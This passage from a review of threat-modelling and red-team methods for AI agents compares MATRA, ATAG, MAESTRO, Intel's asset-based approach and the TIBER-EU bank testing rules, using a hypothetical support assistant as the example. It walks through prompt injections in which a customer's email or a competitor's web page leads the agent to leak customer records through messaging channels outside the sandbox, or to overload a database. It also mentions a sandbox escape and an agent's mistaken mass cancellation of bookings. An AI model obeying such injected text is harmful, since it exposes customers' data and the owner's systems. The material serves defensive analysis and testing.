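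Guru and colleagues concluded that ATT&CK had no entries for the behaviour that made the highest-risk attackers dangerous, such as a model running a whole sequence of attack stages by itself. MITRE has changed the catalogue twice since their mapping. In April 2026 it split "defense evasion", the largest tactic in Anthropic's data, into "stealth" and "defense impairment". An attacker who does the same things may now have a higher tactic count, which is another reason to distrust such counts. In October MITRE added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, along with a campaign involving an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE didn't specify in its summary of the release whether the new entries include autonomous orchestration.

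### Few cases and immature indicators

In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available sources of threat intelligence about attacks on AI. The researchers, who work for Orange Innovation Poland, part of the telecommunications company Orange, searched the academic literature and examined public databases. They concluded that the existing sources provide a foundation but are incomplete.

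They consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable. The incident database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but it records harm involving AI from any cause. Its entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. An analyst interested in attacks would want to filter by the attacker's intent, but contributors fill in the optional fields for such details inconsistently.

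The AI Vulnerability Database is closer to what the shop needs but much smaller. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of concrete cases. The example they reproduce is a real flaw but doesn't involve an attacker. A model assigns a different sentiment to a neutral sentence depending on which country the sentence mentions.

Larger attack counts also need checking. The review cites a study that used a dataset with ATLAS in its name to record 500 attacks on AI systems. The 500 can't be a count of ATLAS's own case studies, because ATLAS had only 33 in September 2025.

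The datasets of example injections used to test filters also vary in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an evaluation in which HiddenLayer recommended four datasets, advised caution with two and rejected five. One rejected dataset has 602,000 samples but no labels and a narrow range of attacks. A filter's score on such a dataset would be a poor guide to its performance on the shop's email, even without adaptive attacks.

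Indicators of compromise, the traces that suggest an attack has taken place, are the least developed part of the field. For ordinary intrusions, these include internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Krawczyk and colleagues give a few equivalents for AI, mostly malicious model files uploaded to the sharing site Hugging Face, and say that coverage of such files is very limited. They suggest looking for models or datasets that resemble known malicious ones, using fingerprints that change only slightly when the file changes slightly. They leave the design and testing of new indicators to future work.

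These methods work better on files than on an injected email. A dishonest customer leaves no malicious file to match, and can reword the instruction or write from a new account each time. The shop would do better to look for the result, by flagging any reply that contains a delivery address that isn't from the sender's own orders. This would catch most such leaks however the customer worded the email.

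## How do the two methods judge the same AI agent?

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assesses an AI agent in a situation similar to the shop's. The agent is a support assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. The user is a solo developer who runs an online booking platform for other businesses. The developer instructs the assistant through Telegram and has added a plugin that lets it read and answer customers' support email.

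This assistant can do much more than the shop's. It can run commands on the developer's computer, browse the web, change files, send messages and remember things between sessions. It also queries the platform's live database, which holds customers' details, bookings and invoices. The website and payment system depend on this database, and its password is in a file in the assistant's workspace. The developer and the platform are hypothetical, but the assistant's abilities and default settings come from OpenClaw's documentation.

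### MATRA's four stages

MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) adapts NIST's risk assessment guide to AI agents. It starts with the harm the owner fears and then considers attackers, so it follows NIST's asset- or impact-oriented approach before becoming adversary-centred.

In the first stage, system analysis, the analyst collects design documents, code and settings, then draws a data flow diagram to identify the assets and trust boundaries. The booking platform has seven assets, including the database, the messaging accounts and the assistant's memory. End users also count as an asset, because someone who controlled the assistant could send them convincing messages in the developer's name.

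The second stage is impact assessment. The analyst keeps only the threat sources that have a credible motive and a way to reach the system. Van hamme and colleagues kept four: a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with capability between those two, and accidents. The owner then rates the harm from each asset losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The case study produced nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with high impact. Because these ratings are so similar, the ranking of scenarios has to depend mostly on likelihood.

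In the third stage, the analyst builds an attack tree for each scenario. Below the scenario are the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve for the harm to occur. Each objective has techniques, and each technique has vectors, which are the concrete ways to use it in this system. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and injection through a support email is a vector. The analyst takes the techniques from public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and uses the data flow diagram to help find the vectors.

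The fourth stage turns the tree into a risk score.

### The highest, then the lowest

The analyst rates each vector in two ways. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires. It is high if the attacker has at least that much skill, moderate if they fall one grade short, and low if they fall two grades short. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. A table combines the two ratings into one likelihood for the vector:

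| Capability fit | Low chance despite controls | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

To get from the vectors to the whole scenario, the analyst takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because an attacker can choose the easiest vector. The analyst then takes the lowest of those results, because the attacker has to achieve every objective and the hardest one limits the attack. If Lᵢⱼ is the likelihood of vector j for objective i, then:

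scenario likelihood = minᵢ (maxⱼ Lᵢⱼ)

Suppose one objective has vectors rated low, moderate and high, and another has vectors rated low and moderate. The objectives are then rated high and moderate, so the scenario is rated moderate.

Finally, the analyst multiplies likelihood by impact, counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. A score of 9 is very high, 6 is high, 3 or 4 is moderate, 2 is low and 1 is very low. A scenario with high impact can't score below 3 unless the owner reduces the harm itself, for instance by storing less data. The scenarios that follow all have high impact, so controls that reduce only likelihood can lower their scores to 3 at best.

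### A customer who wants other customers' data

In the scenario closest to the shop's, a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' personal details and booking records. The customer's two objectives are to manipulate the model and to get the data out.

To manipulate the model, the customer sends a support email with an instruction hidden in an attachment. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of this objective as high in every set-up, because the assistant's job is to read customer email.

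Once manipulated, the assistant can look up the records and send them out by running a command that uploads them to a server or by emailing them. It can also put them in a web address in its Telegram reply to the developer, and the Telegram app may load that address without anyone clicking on it.

By default, OpenClaw runs the assistant's commands without a sandbox. An attacker is then highly likely to achieve both objectives, the impact is high, and the risk score is 9.

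Now suppose the developer turns on a sandbox with no network access. Commands inside it can no longer upload anything. But the tool that sends messages runs in OpenClaw's gateway, the process that connects the assistant to its messaging channels, and the gateway is outside the sandbox. Email and Telegram therefore still work, so getting the data out is as likely as before and the risk is still 9. (The researchers assume that the assistant can still reach the database from inside the sandbox, since it would be useless otherwise.)

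OpenClaw's documentation supports this account. Its sandboxing guide lists the gateway as "not sandboxed", along with any tool the user exempts. Other agents have similar gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools and any connected MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. To contain those too, users have to run the whole program in an isolated environment.

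In the last set-up, the developer keeps the sandbox and adds two controls. An allow-list limits who the assistant can email, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites any web address that carries data before a reply reaches the messaging channel. The customer can still manipulate the model as easily as before, but the manipulated model can do less. Van hamme and colleagues now rate the likelihood of every way of sending data out as low. The least likely objective determines the scenario's likelihood, so that is also low, and the risk falls to 3.

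The sandbox had no effect on the score when the developer turned it on, but the final result depends on it. If the developer turned it off and kept the other two controls, a command could upload the data and the risk would return to 9. Under MATRA's rule, closing one route does not lower the score while an equally easy one remains open. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible vectors together, which would show the sandbox as progress.

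Deciding who belongs on the allow-list is a more serious problem. The assistant can't answer support email unless customers are on the list, and the attacker is a customer. If the list includes all customers, the assistant can still email him other people's bookings as ordinary text, which contains no web address to remove. The rating of low seems to require a list that the attacker isn't on, and it is hard to see how this developer could write one. David C's rule would fit better, because an assistant limited to the sender's own records would have nothing worth stealing to put in the reply. The developer could also approve each email before it goes out, but that would take up much of the time that the assistant saves.

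The low rating for uploads also assumes that an attacker cannot escape the sandbox, but a researcher did so in one of the OpenClaw attacks that MITRE investigated.

### The same three set-ups on a checklist

Suppose an assessor also judges the assistant against a short checklist. The checklist below and the answers about logging and shutdown are invented for illustration.

| Requirement | Default | Sandbox without network access | Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation |
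|---|---|---|---|
| The database requires a password | Met | Met | Met |
| The assistant's commands run in a sandbox without network access | Unmet | Met | Met |
| The developer logs every tool call | Met | Met | Met |
| The developer can shut the assistant down quickly | Met | Met | Met |
| **Requirements met** | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **MATRA's risk that customer data leaks** | 9 | 9 | 3 |

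Turning on the sandbox completes the checklist but leaves the risk at 9. Adding the outbound controls cuts the risk to 3 without changing the checklist result. A developer who relied on the checklist would stop after the sandbox, leaving the customer's easiest routes open.

The password item has a similar weakness. The assessor is right to tick it, because the database refuses connections without a password, but the assistant can read the file that contains the password.

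Someone who writes checklists could fairly object that this checklist is a bad one and needs only one more item, such as "a control limits every channel through which the assistant can send data out". Only the last set-up would meet that requirement, not the default or the sandbox alone, so the checklist would have exposed the gap without attack trees. The item would also be useful for other agents, including coding assistants whose sandboxes cover only some of their tools.

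I think this reply is right, with a reservation about the word "every". An assessor would easily think of email and web requests but might well leave out a Telegram reply whose only recipient is the developer, because it isn't obvious that such a reply can deliver data to a stranger. To judge the item properly, the assessor has to list everything that leaves the assistant and work out where it could end up, which is much the same work as drawing MATRA's diagram. But only the first assessor has to discover the Telegram route, because somebody can then add it to the notes that accompany the requirement.

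The extra item could still mislead an assessor who checked only that an allow-list exists, because the list might include every customer.

An assessor could get even the simple sandbox item wrong, depending on which document they read. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, has a diagram that labels the sandbox as the default, but according to OpenClaw's sandboxing documentation, sandboxing is off by default. An assessor who read only the diagram could tick the item for an assistant with no sandbox, though a quick test would reveal the error.

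### A harmful mistake without an attacker

Another of MATRA's scenarios has no attacker. The developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that bookings be unpaid, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system tries to issue refunds, and the revenue reports are wrong.

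Van hamme and colleagues use the same kind of tree for accidents. For an accident to happen, the model must write a wrong command and the command must change the data. They rate the likelihood of the first as moderate, because models sometimes make such mistakes, and of the second as high, because the assistant can write to the database without restriction. The lower rating sets the overall likelihood, which is therefore moderate. Combined with a high impact, this gives a risk of 6.

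If the developer gives the assistant a read-only database role, a wrong command can't change anything, so the second rating falls to low and the risk to 3. A sandbox without network access makes no difference, because the assistant needs the database to do its work.

Read-only access also prevents the assistant from carrying out the developer's request correctly, which is a serious drawback if its job includes cancelling bookings. Van hamme and colleagues suggest another control, in which the database runs the change provisionally and a person confirms it before it becomes permanent. The developer might then notice that the command would cancel far more bookings than expected.

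The score of 6 depends on two choices the researchers made. First, they cap the likelihood of an accident at the chance that the mistake occurs, which they rate as moderate. If they had used their table for combining an attacker's ratings, that moderate chance and the high chance that nothing stops the mistake would have given a high likelihood and a risk of 9. Second, they use the highest impact rating from any source, which is high because of the damage an attacker could do to the database. Their impact assessment rates accidental damage as moderate, and using that rating would have given a risk of 4 by default and 2 with read-only access. The read-only role lowers the score under either alternative, so the case for it doesn't depend on these choices.

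An analyst who considered only adversaries would have no reason to trace this scenario, since nobody in it intends harm. By its own description, the OpenClaw community's threat model is limited to "adversarial threats", of which it lists 22, so a developer would need another way to consider mistakes. An analyst using MATRA finds the problem by considering what would happen if the booking records were wrong before considering who or what might make them wrong.

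A checklist might catch it too. Many include an item on least privilege, which means giving an account only the rights its work requires, and the assistant's unrestricted access to the database looks like a clear failure. But the developer could answer that the assistant needs to change bookings because it has to cancel them, and a reasonable assessor might accept that. The developer would find it harder to dispute an item that requires a person to approve changes to many records at once.

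MATRA also covers a third harm to the same database. A competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the assistant to research, and the assistant then runs a query so demanding that the booking platform stops working for everyone. Each harm responds to a different control:

| Harm | Source | Default risk | Controls | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation | 3 |
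| The platform stops working | Competitor | 9 | Limits on how long queries run, what they cost and how many connections they use | 3 |
| Booking records are wrong | Accident | 6 | Read-only database role | 3 |

Read-only access wouldn't prevent the leak, because stealing data only requires reading it. It wouldn't prevent the demanding query either. A single checklist item on whether the owner has secured the database would therefore be almost impossible to judge.

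### How reliable are the scores?

All of these scores come from expert judgement. The researchers tried to limit subjectivity by using only three grades and recording a rating for each node, so that anyone who disagrees can see where. But with so few grades, changing one rating can change the result a great deal. For example, if another analyst thought that getting data out by email takes only basic skill, the malicious customer's capability fit would be high, and the likelihood couldn't fall below moderate even if the allow-list worked well. The risk with all the controls in place would then be 6 instead of 3.

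Van hamme and colleagues suggest using red-team results or records from real operation to improve the ratings. This would be fairly easy for the mistaken cancellation, because the developer could give the assistant the same request a few hundred times on a copy of the database and count the errors.

The MATRA paper also acknowledges that taking the highest rating among an objective's vectors, and then the lowest among the objectives, may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. An objective with five moderate vectors gets the same rating as an objective with one. If each vector independently had a 30% chance of working, the attack-tree formula for alternatives would put the chance that at least one works at about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The rule can also overestimate risk. If a scenario requires two objectives, each with an independent 30% chance, an attacker would achieve both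 only 9% of the time, but MATRA would rate the scenario the same as a single such objective.

A tree also includes only what the analyst already knows or the catalogues already list. When somebody discovers a new technique, the analyst can at least see which objective it belongs under and which scenarios it affects. MATRA has so far been demonstrated on a single agent, and the researchers expect that it may need changes for systems in which agents pass work to each other.

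### Attack graphs for several agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to work out the attack routes in systems of several agents. It extends MulVAL, an established tool for analysing computer networks, which applies rules to a list of facts. The facts describe which agents exist, which model each one uses, which agents pass output to which, and their known weaknesses. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it receives the user's input, its model has a relevant recorded weakness, and nothing sanitises the input. The program can then use that result as a fact in the next rule, and so on until it reaches a harmful outcome.

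The facts about missing safeguards are, in effect, unmet items from a checklist. The program makes good use of them by showing what each gap would allow an attacker to do next. However, in the rules that include a safeguard, recording it as present removes that step from the graph completely. Adaptive attacks have got past many published defences against prompt injection, so a graph that assumes an input filter blocks every attack could miss a route that the filter only makes harder.

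One of the two case studies is an automated email system in which an orchestrator directs four other agents that fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer messages. An attacker first sends an email that gets the system to reveal some of its instructions. A second email leads the answering agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with their senders, subjects and opening words. The program's graph reproduced this attack.

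However, the researchers wrote the rules with this attack in mind, so the result shows that ATAG can represent a known attack but is only weak evidence that it would discover a new one. The rule for the data leak requires the system's instructions to leak first. If the owner kept the instructions from leaking, the graph would show the mailbox as safe, even though a lucky attacker might still get the data with the second email alone.

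Gandhi and colleagues calculate the risk of a route by multiplying the scores along it, whereas MATRA uses the lowest score. Three steps scored 0.8 each would give about 0.51, which makes long routes look less dangerous than short ones. They estimate the likelihood of each weakness from attack success rates in their own database. These rates are measured, which is an advantage over MATRA's expert ratings. But the database had only 44 records at publication, drawn from three papers and their own attacks. A success rate for one attack on one version of a model also may not apply to a different system. They left tests on larger systems for later.

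### Working through the layers

MAESTRO, another framework for agents, organises the analysis by layers. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He argues that STRIDE is a good starting point but doesn't address data poisoning or agents' unpredictable behaviour, and that PASTA lacks detailed guidance on AI weaknesses. His seven layers are:

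1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers build agents with
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other applications

The analyst divides the system into layers, each of which comes with a list of threats, then goes through each list and looks for threats that cross layers. The analyst then rates each threat's likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and implements and monitors them.

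MAESTRO covers a wider range of threats than MATRA's case study. Its lists include tampering with the tools that monitor an agent and compromised libraries in the agent's framework. An analyst who started with one feared harm to one database might never think of either.

The layers are less helpful for the booking assistant's leak. The database belongs in layer 2, the sandbox in layer 4 and the misuse of the messaging tool in layer 7. An analyst going through the layers in order could note the sandbox as a strength and move on. The analyst can discover that messages bypass the sandbox in the step on cross-layer threats, but gets little help there in tracing the route. Huang asks for the likelihood and impact of each threat, whereas MATRA has a rule for rating the combination.

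Huang later applied the framework to OpenClaw's code. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) lists prompt injection through messaging channels as the first threat and rates it as critical. That rating is useful to anyone who installs OpenClaw, but it can't account for what a particular user has connected to the product. The same injection would do much less damage to someone whose assistant only had access to a shopping list.

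*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change to an older method, adding a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. This would help an analyst who knows little about prompt injection and would otherwise overlook it. The paper also describes models trained to find threats in system diagrams automatically. The roughly 1,200 training examples were computer-generated and may be tidier than the diagrams real companies draw. Even a good model could find the booking assistant's problem only if the diagram showed the messaging tool outside the sandbox.

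### Intel's case for starting from assets

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel argue against starting from attacks in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025). They object that a defender using a catalogue such as ATLAS has to work out, step by step, whether each attack could succeed against the product, and analyse the product again when researchers publish a new attack. The defender also needs to see inside every part of the system, which is rarely possible when the model or its training data comes from another company.

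They propose doing the analysis in the opposite direction. For each weakness in the product, the defender records which AI asset it affects and what it would let an attacker do to that asset. They define eight types of asset, such as inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters. They also divide confidentiality, integrity and availability into nine capabilities, because "can read" and "can write" are too crude. One capability, "contribute", means adding to an asset without being able to read the rest of it. The malicious customer has this capability over the booking assistant's input, because he can't see the developer's instructions but can add text that the model will read alongside them.

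The defender also keeps a collection of known attacks, each described by the minimum capabilities it requires. A program compares these attacks with the weaknesses. An attack is possible if each capability it requires is provided by at least one weakness. MATRA's rule has the same structure, since any vector is enough for an objective but the attacker needs every objective. However, MATRA uses three grades, while Intel's program outputs only yes or no.

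The defender can reuse this work when a new attack appears by adding one entry to the collection and running the comparison again. For a component from another company, the defender writes down an assumption about what an attacker could have done to it and gives reasons, such as the supplier's reputation or records of where the component came from.

One example is an agent that writes and builds software in the programming language Rust. In the attack, the agent includes a malicious package from a public source in place of an internal one with the same name. The attack depends on the agent's ability to change the project's files and to start a build. The developers want the agent to do both, so someone looking at either ability alone would probably see nothing wrong.

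Intel's method uses the word "asset" more narrowly than MATRA does. Its eight asset types are parts of an AI system, and an analyst would have to decide which type covers the platform's booking records. In MATRA, the database is an asset because the owner would suffer if its contents leaked. MATRA therefore seems better for a small business with one assistant, and Intel's method for a company that has to check many products against a growing list of attacks.

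Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe the two directions as complementary and expect defenders to benefit most from using both. Their program also depends on its collection of attacks, so it would miss the mistaken cancellation unless somebody had added an entry for an unintended harm.

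## How is a red team organised to test documented controls?

A red team, a group authorised to attack the system, can check expert ratings such as MATRA's by testing the defences. Before it starts, somebody has to decide what it may attack and for how long, who else may know about the test, and what to do if the team gets stuck. Financial regulators have published detailed answers to these questions, because some of them have been arranging such tests on banks for more than a decade.

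### Arranging an attack on a bank

Under the British scheme, CBEST, banks and other firms that matter to the whole financial system undergo live tests of how well they detect and respond to the most relevant kinds of attack. The scheme reached its tenth anniversary in 2024 (Bank of England, *2024 CBEST Thematic*, 2024).

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). According to the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), national authorities may choose whether to adopt it, and organisations of any size or sector may use it.

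The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems, requires some firms to undergo such tests at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) explains. The law's term for them is "threat-led penetration testing". The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), apply to the most important banks, for example, and to payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified. The Commission modelled these rules on the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, so a firm that follows the framework can also meet the rules.

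An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system at a time. The ECB considers such tests useful but says they don't show how a targeted attack would unfold across a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. TIBER-EU testers therefore imitate attackers who might plausibly target the bank being tested, and they attack its live systems.

### Who knows about the test

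TIBER-EU and the DORA rules divide the work among five groups:

| Group | Who they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few senior or expert staff at the bank | Plan the test, manage its risks and stop it if necessary |
| Threat intelligence provider | An outside company | Finds out who might attack the bank and how, and proposes scenarios |
| Red team | Testers, usually from outside | Carry out the attack |
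| Blue team | The bank's other staff, including its defenders, and relevant staff at its suppliers | Defend the bank as usual, unaware of the test |
| Test managers | Staff of the public authority | Check that the test follows the rules, and approve the main documents |

The blue team must not know about the test. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew would be more alert than on a normal day, which would change the result. The bank therefore tells only the people running the test and its own top management, and everyone involved uses a code name where possible.

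Because the test is kept secret from the defenders, one who finds an intruder may call the police or warn other banks. The ECB wants members of the control team to be at the top of the bank's incident-reporting chain, so that they hear of any detection early and can stop a false alarm from spreading. The control team can also halt the test at any time if it threatens to damage a system.

If someone compromises the secrecy or quality of the test, the test manager can refuse to recognise it. The bank may continue the test for its own benefit, but it won't receive the official attestation.

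### From the first letter to the last report

A TIBER-EU test has three phases. The preparation phase begins when the authority notifies the bank and lasts up to six months. The bank chooses its control team, hires the other companies, and lists the critical functions that the test will cover, such as making payments. For each system that supports those functions, it sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach. A flag might be reading a certain record, which would show a loss of confidentiality, or changing it, which would show a loss of integrity.

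The testing phase starts with four to six weeks of intelligence work. The provider studies likely attackers and looks at the bank as an outsider would, searching for leaked passwords, exposed systems and revealing posts by employees. The control team then selects at least three scenarios. At most one may depart from the evidence about current attackers, for instance to try a technique the provider expects in future. This exception is useful for a new kind of system, because the record of past attacks is short.

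The testers spend another two or three weeks turning the scenarios into a plan, then attack for at least 12 weeks. They report to the control team and the test managers every week. They don't have to follow the plan exactly, since a real attacker would look for another way around an obstacle, but they need approval to change the plan itself.

In the closure phase, the bank has ten weeks after the attack for both sides' reports and a joint review. Once the authority has assessed the reports, the bank has eight weeks to deliver a summary and a plan for fixing what the testers found. If the bank uses all the time allowed and the attack lasts 12 weeks, the whole process takes between 14 and 15 months, plus the authority's assessment time.

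The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* lists four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. CBEST differs from TIBER-EU partly in its labels, because the ECB counts the intelligence work and the attack as two parts of one phase. CBEST's closure phase includes remediation, a debrief and a step for supervision.

### Helping a team that is stuck

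If the plan gives the testers four weeks to get into a bank's network from outside and they don't succeed, the control team may give them an ordinary employee's account so that they can continue from there. This kind of help, called a leg-up, can also be information, such as a description of how an internal system works.

The ECB justifies leg-ups by comparing testers with real attackers, who may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits. If the testers got no help, a bank with strong outer defences would also learn nothing about its inner ones. But the control team is not allowed to hand over a flag or switch off a security control. The testers and the control team plan likely leg-ups in advance, with deadlines, and the test manager has to approve any additions.

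The red team's report must list every leg-up. Otherwise, a reader might conclude that the testers broke in from outside without help when the bank had given them an account. The record also helps keep readers from overrating the outer defences. If the testers needed a leg-up because they ran out of time, those defences delayed them for four weeks, but that doesn't prove they would have stopped a patient attacker.

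If the defenders detect the testers and can't disregard what they have seen, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, when the test would otherwise end too early, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows a limited form of "purple teaming", in which the red and blue teams cooperate. In one version, the defenders let the testers resume after detecting them. Time spent on purple teaming still counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a bank could in principle meet it with a test that was secret for only part of that time.

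### Replaying the attack

After the attack, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team uses that report to write its own, matching each step of the attack with whatever the defenders noticed and the log entries that show it.

A weakness of this order is that defenders who know what the testers did can search old logs and find traces that nobody noticed at the time. These traces are useful because they show what the bank could have detected, but they aren't detections. The blue team should therefore record when somebody first raised the alarm as well as which log entry matches the attack.

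The two teams then go through the attack together, step by step. The testers explain what they did and what they could have done with more time, and the defenders explain what they saw. A separate purple-team exercise covers whatever remains, including routes that the testers had no chance to try.

The remediation plan must give the cause of each problem, the proposed fix, its priority and expected completion date, and the people responsible. Under the European Commission's rules, it must also cover the risk of not fixing the problem and, where relevant, the risk of fixing it. At the shop, for example, removing delivery addresses from the assistant's lookups would make it less able to help honest customers.

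A TIBER-EU test has no pass mark. The ECB describes it as a snapshot from which the bank should learn, not a comprehensive assessment. The attestation confirms that the bank conducted the test properly and lists any critical functions that were in scope but went untested. It does not certify to customers or insurers that the bank is secure. A bank can receive an attestation even if the testers captured every flag, but may not receive one if it was tipped off about the test, even if it defended itself perfectly.

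### From a documented control to a test

The shop can't afford a 12-week attack, but it can copy the arrangement on a small scale. The owner acts as the control team and hires a tester who had no part in building the assistant. The clerk who reviews the log doesn't know about the test. There is probably no public authority to supervise the test, but an auditor or a large business customer might agree to read the plan.

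The plan starts from the shop's documentation. Each control gets a row, and the first five columns are complete before the test begins:

- The control's name.
- The claim, which is what the documentation promises.
- The assumed attacker, including what that person knows.
- The route that the control should stop or reveal.
- The test, including the number of attempts.

The last two columns list the evidence to record and the verdict. The owner and the tester also agree on the evidence before the test, because nobody can record a tool call afterwards if the software didn't log it.

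The documents that DORA requires already contain much of this information, but they organise it by attack scenario, so a reader who wants to know about one control has to collect the relevant pieces. The European Commission's list of contents for a test plan includes the simulated attacker, the target, the flags and the expected route. The red team's report covers successful and unsuccessful routes, and the blue team's report covers detections.

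Four verdicts are possible. "Held" means that an attempt reached the control, which stopped it as claimed. "Detected" means that the attempt went through, but a person noticed it or an alert went off within the documented time limit. "Failed" means that the control neither stopped nor revealed the attempt as claimed. "Not exercised" means that no attempt reached the control. For a control meant only to detect attacks, "detected" is the best possible result.

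Suppose the shop has now adopted two further measures. Its code limits each lookup to orders from the verified sender of the email, and an automatic check alerts the owner to any reply that contains another customer's delivery address. A clerk still reviews the log once a week. The tester uses two invented customers, one to write the emails and one whose address is the target. The results in this example are also invented:

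| Control | Claim | Assumed attacker | Route | Test | Evidence to record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup limit | The assistant receives only the verified sender's orders | A customer who knows about the limit | An email causes a lookup of someone else's order | The tester writes as one invented customer and seeks the other's address, in 200 attempts | Each email, the lookup that the model requested, the code's response, the reply | **Held.** The model requested the other customer's order 31 times, and the code refused every time |
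| Check on replies | The owner gets an alert within an hour if a reply contains another customer's address | The same customer, after getting past the lookup limit | A reply carries the address out | No reply contains the address, so the owner supplies 20 drafts that do | The drafts, the alerts and their times | **Not exercised** at first, then **detected** in all 20 cases with a leg-up |
| Weekly log review | The clerk reports suspicious lookups within seven days | A customer who tries repeatedly | Many attempts over several days | The clerk does the usual review without knowing about the test | The log, the clerk's notes, the time of any alarm | **Failed.** The clerk initialled the log but didn't report the 31 refused lookups |

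The first verdict rests on only 31 of the 200 attempts. In the other 169, the model never requested the forbidden lookup, so the code had nothing to refuse. Those attempts are evidence about the model, which might behave differently next month. If the tester had recorded only the replies, all 200 attempts would have looked the same.

The second row shows why leg-ups are useful even in a small test. A good early control prevents attacks from reaching the later ones, and a tester could easily mistake this for evidence that the later controls work too. By supplying drafts that already contain the address, the owner starts the test at a later step without switching off the lookup limit. But the result covers only the check itself. An attacker who had got past the limit might also know how to disguise an address, and the 20 drafts didn't test that.

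On a control checklist, the log review would probably have passed on the clerk's initials alone. The remediation plan should do more than tell the clerk to be more careful. If refused lookups are mixed in with several thousand ordinary lines, it would be better for the software to list them on a separate page.

A verdict of "held" also requires evidence that the control stopped the attempts. If the order database was down that morning, every lookup would have failed, whether or not the limit worked. The tester can rule this out by having the invented customer ask about her own order before and after the attempts.

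### Testing by control or by goal

The table organises the test by control. Every documented measure gets a verdict or is marked "not exercised", and the shop can divide the work among several testers or repeat one row after a change. But nobody tests a control that the shop never wrote down.

The owner can instead organise the test by attacker goal, as TIBER-EU does with its flags, and ask the tester to obtain the invented customer's address by any permitted means. The tester might pose as that customer, and if the shop's method of verifying senders is weak, the code returns the order. The check on replies raises no alert because the address belongs to the apparent sender. The tester therefore obtains the address even though both new controls work as documented.

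Testing the three rows would not have revealed this gap, because it is in a step that both controls depend on but do not check. The table should have had a separate row for the word "verified" in the first claim. Someone writing the table carefully might have noticed this, but a tester with a goal has a strong reason to look for it.

Testing by goal has the opposite problem. A tester who succeeds on the first morning has no reason to try the lookup limit, so the owner learns nothing about it. The ECB's rules reduce this problem by requiring several scenarios, with at least one each for confidentiality, integrity and availability. But the ECB acknowledges that testers still won't necessarily target every critical function in scope, because their targets depend on the scenarios and the route they take.

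A shop with a few days of a tester's time could have the tester pursue the goal first and then test the rows of the table that are still blank. In this order, the clerk isn't forewarned, and the tester looks for gaps before the shop's list can influence the search. The reverse order may be better if the controls are new, because a quick pass through the table would find simple faults that aren't worth an expert's time.

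### What changes when the target is an agent

The financial rules assume that the target behaves in much the same way each time. An agent may not, so the plan should require repeated attempts and fix their number and the verdict rule in advance. Otherwise, the tester could stop after the first success, or the owner could ask for more attempts until the average looked better. For the lookup limit, one disclosed address in 200 attempts should count as a failure, because the claim allows no exceptions. For a filter that is only claimed to reduce the number of injections, the owner has to choose an acceptable rate.

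The tester also needs to record the version of the model, the developer's instructions and the list of tools. If the supplier replaces the model during testing, the attempts before and after the change belong to separate tests. DORA's maximum interval of three years between tests would be far too long for a system whose model can change this way. The shop could have a program repeat the table's tests after every change and pay for a human tester less often.

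**Third-party tools.** The shop may not own the model, the mail service or the software that connects them. Permission to attack the assistant doesn't extend to a supplier's systems, and the European Commission forbids testers to include systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation. The ECB recommends that banks' contracts with suppliers allow such tests. Without permission, the tester can replace a supplier's tool with an imitation, but the verdict then applies only to the shop's side of the connection. A supplier that notices the attack may also suspend the shop's account, so the owner needs a contact at the supplier.

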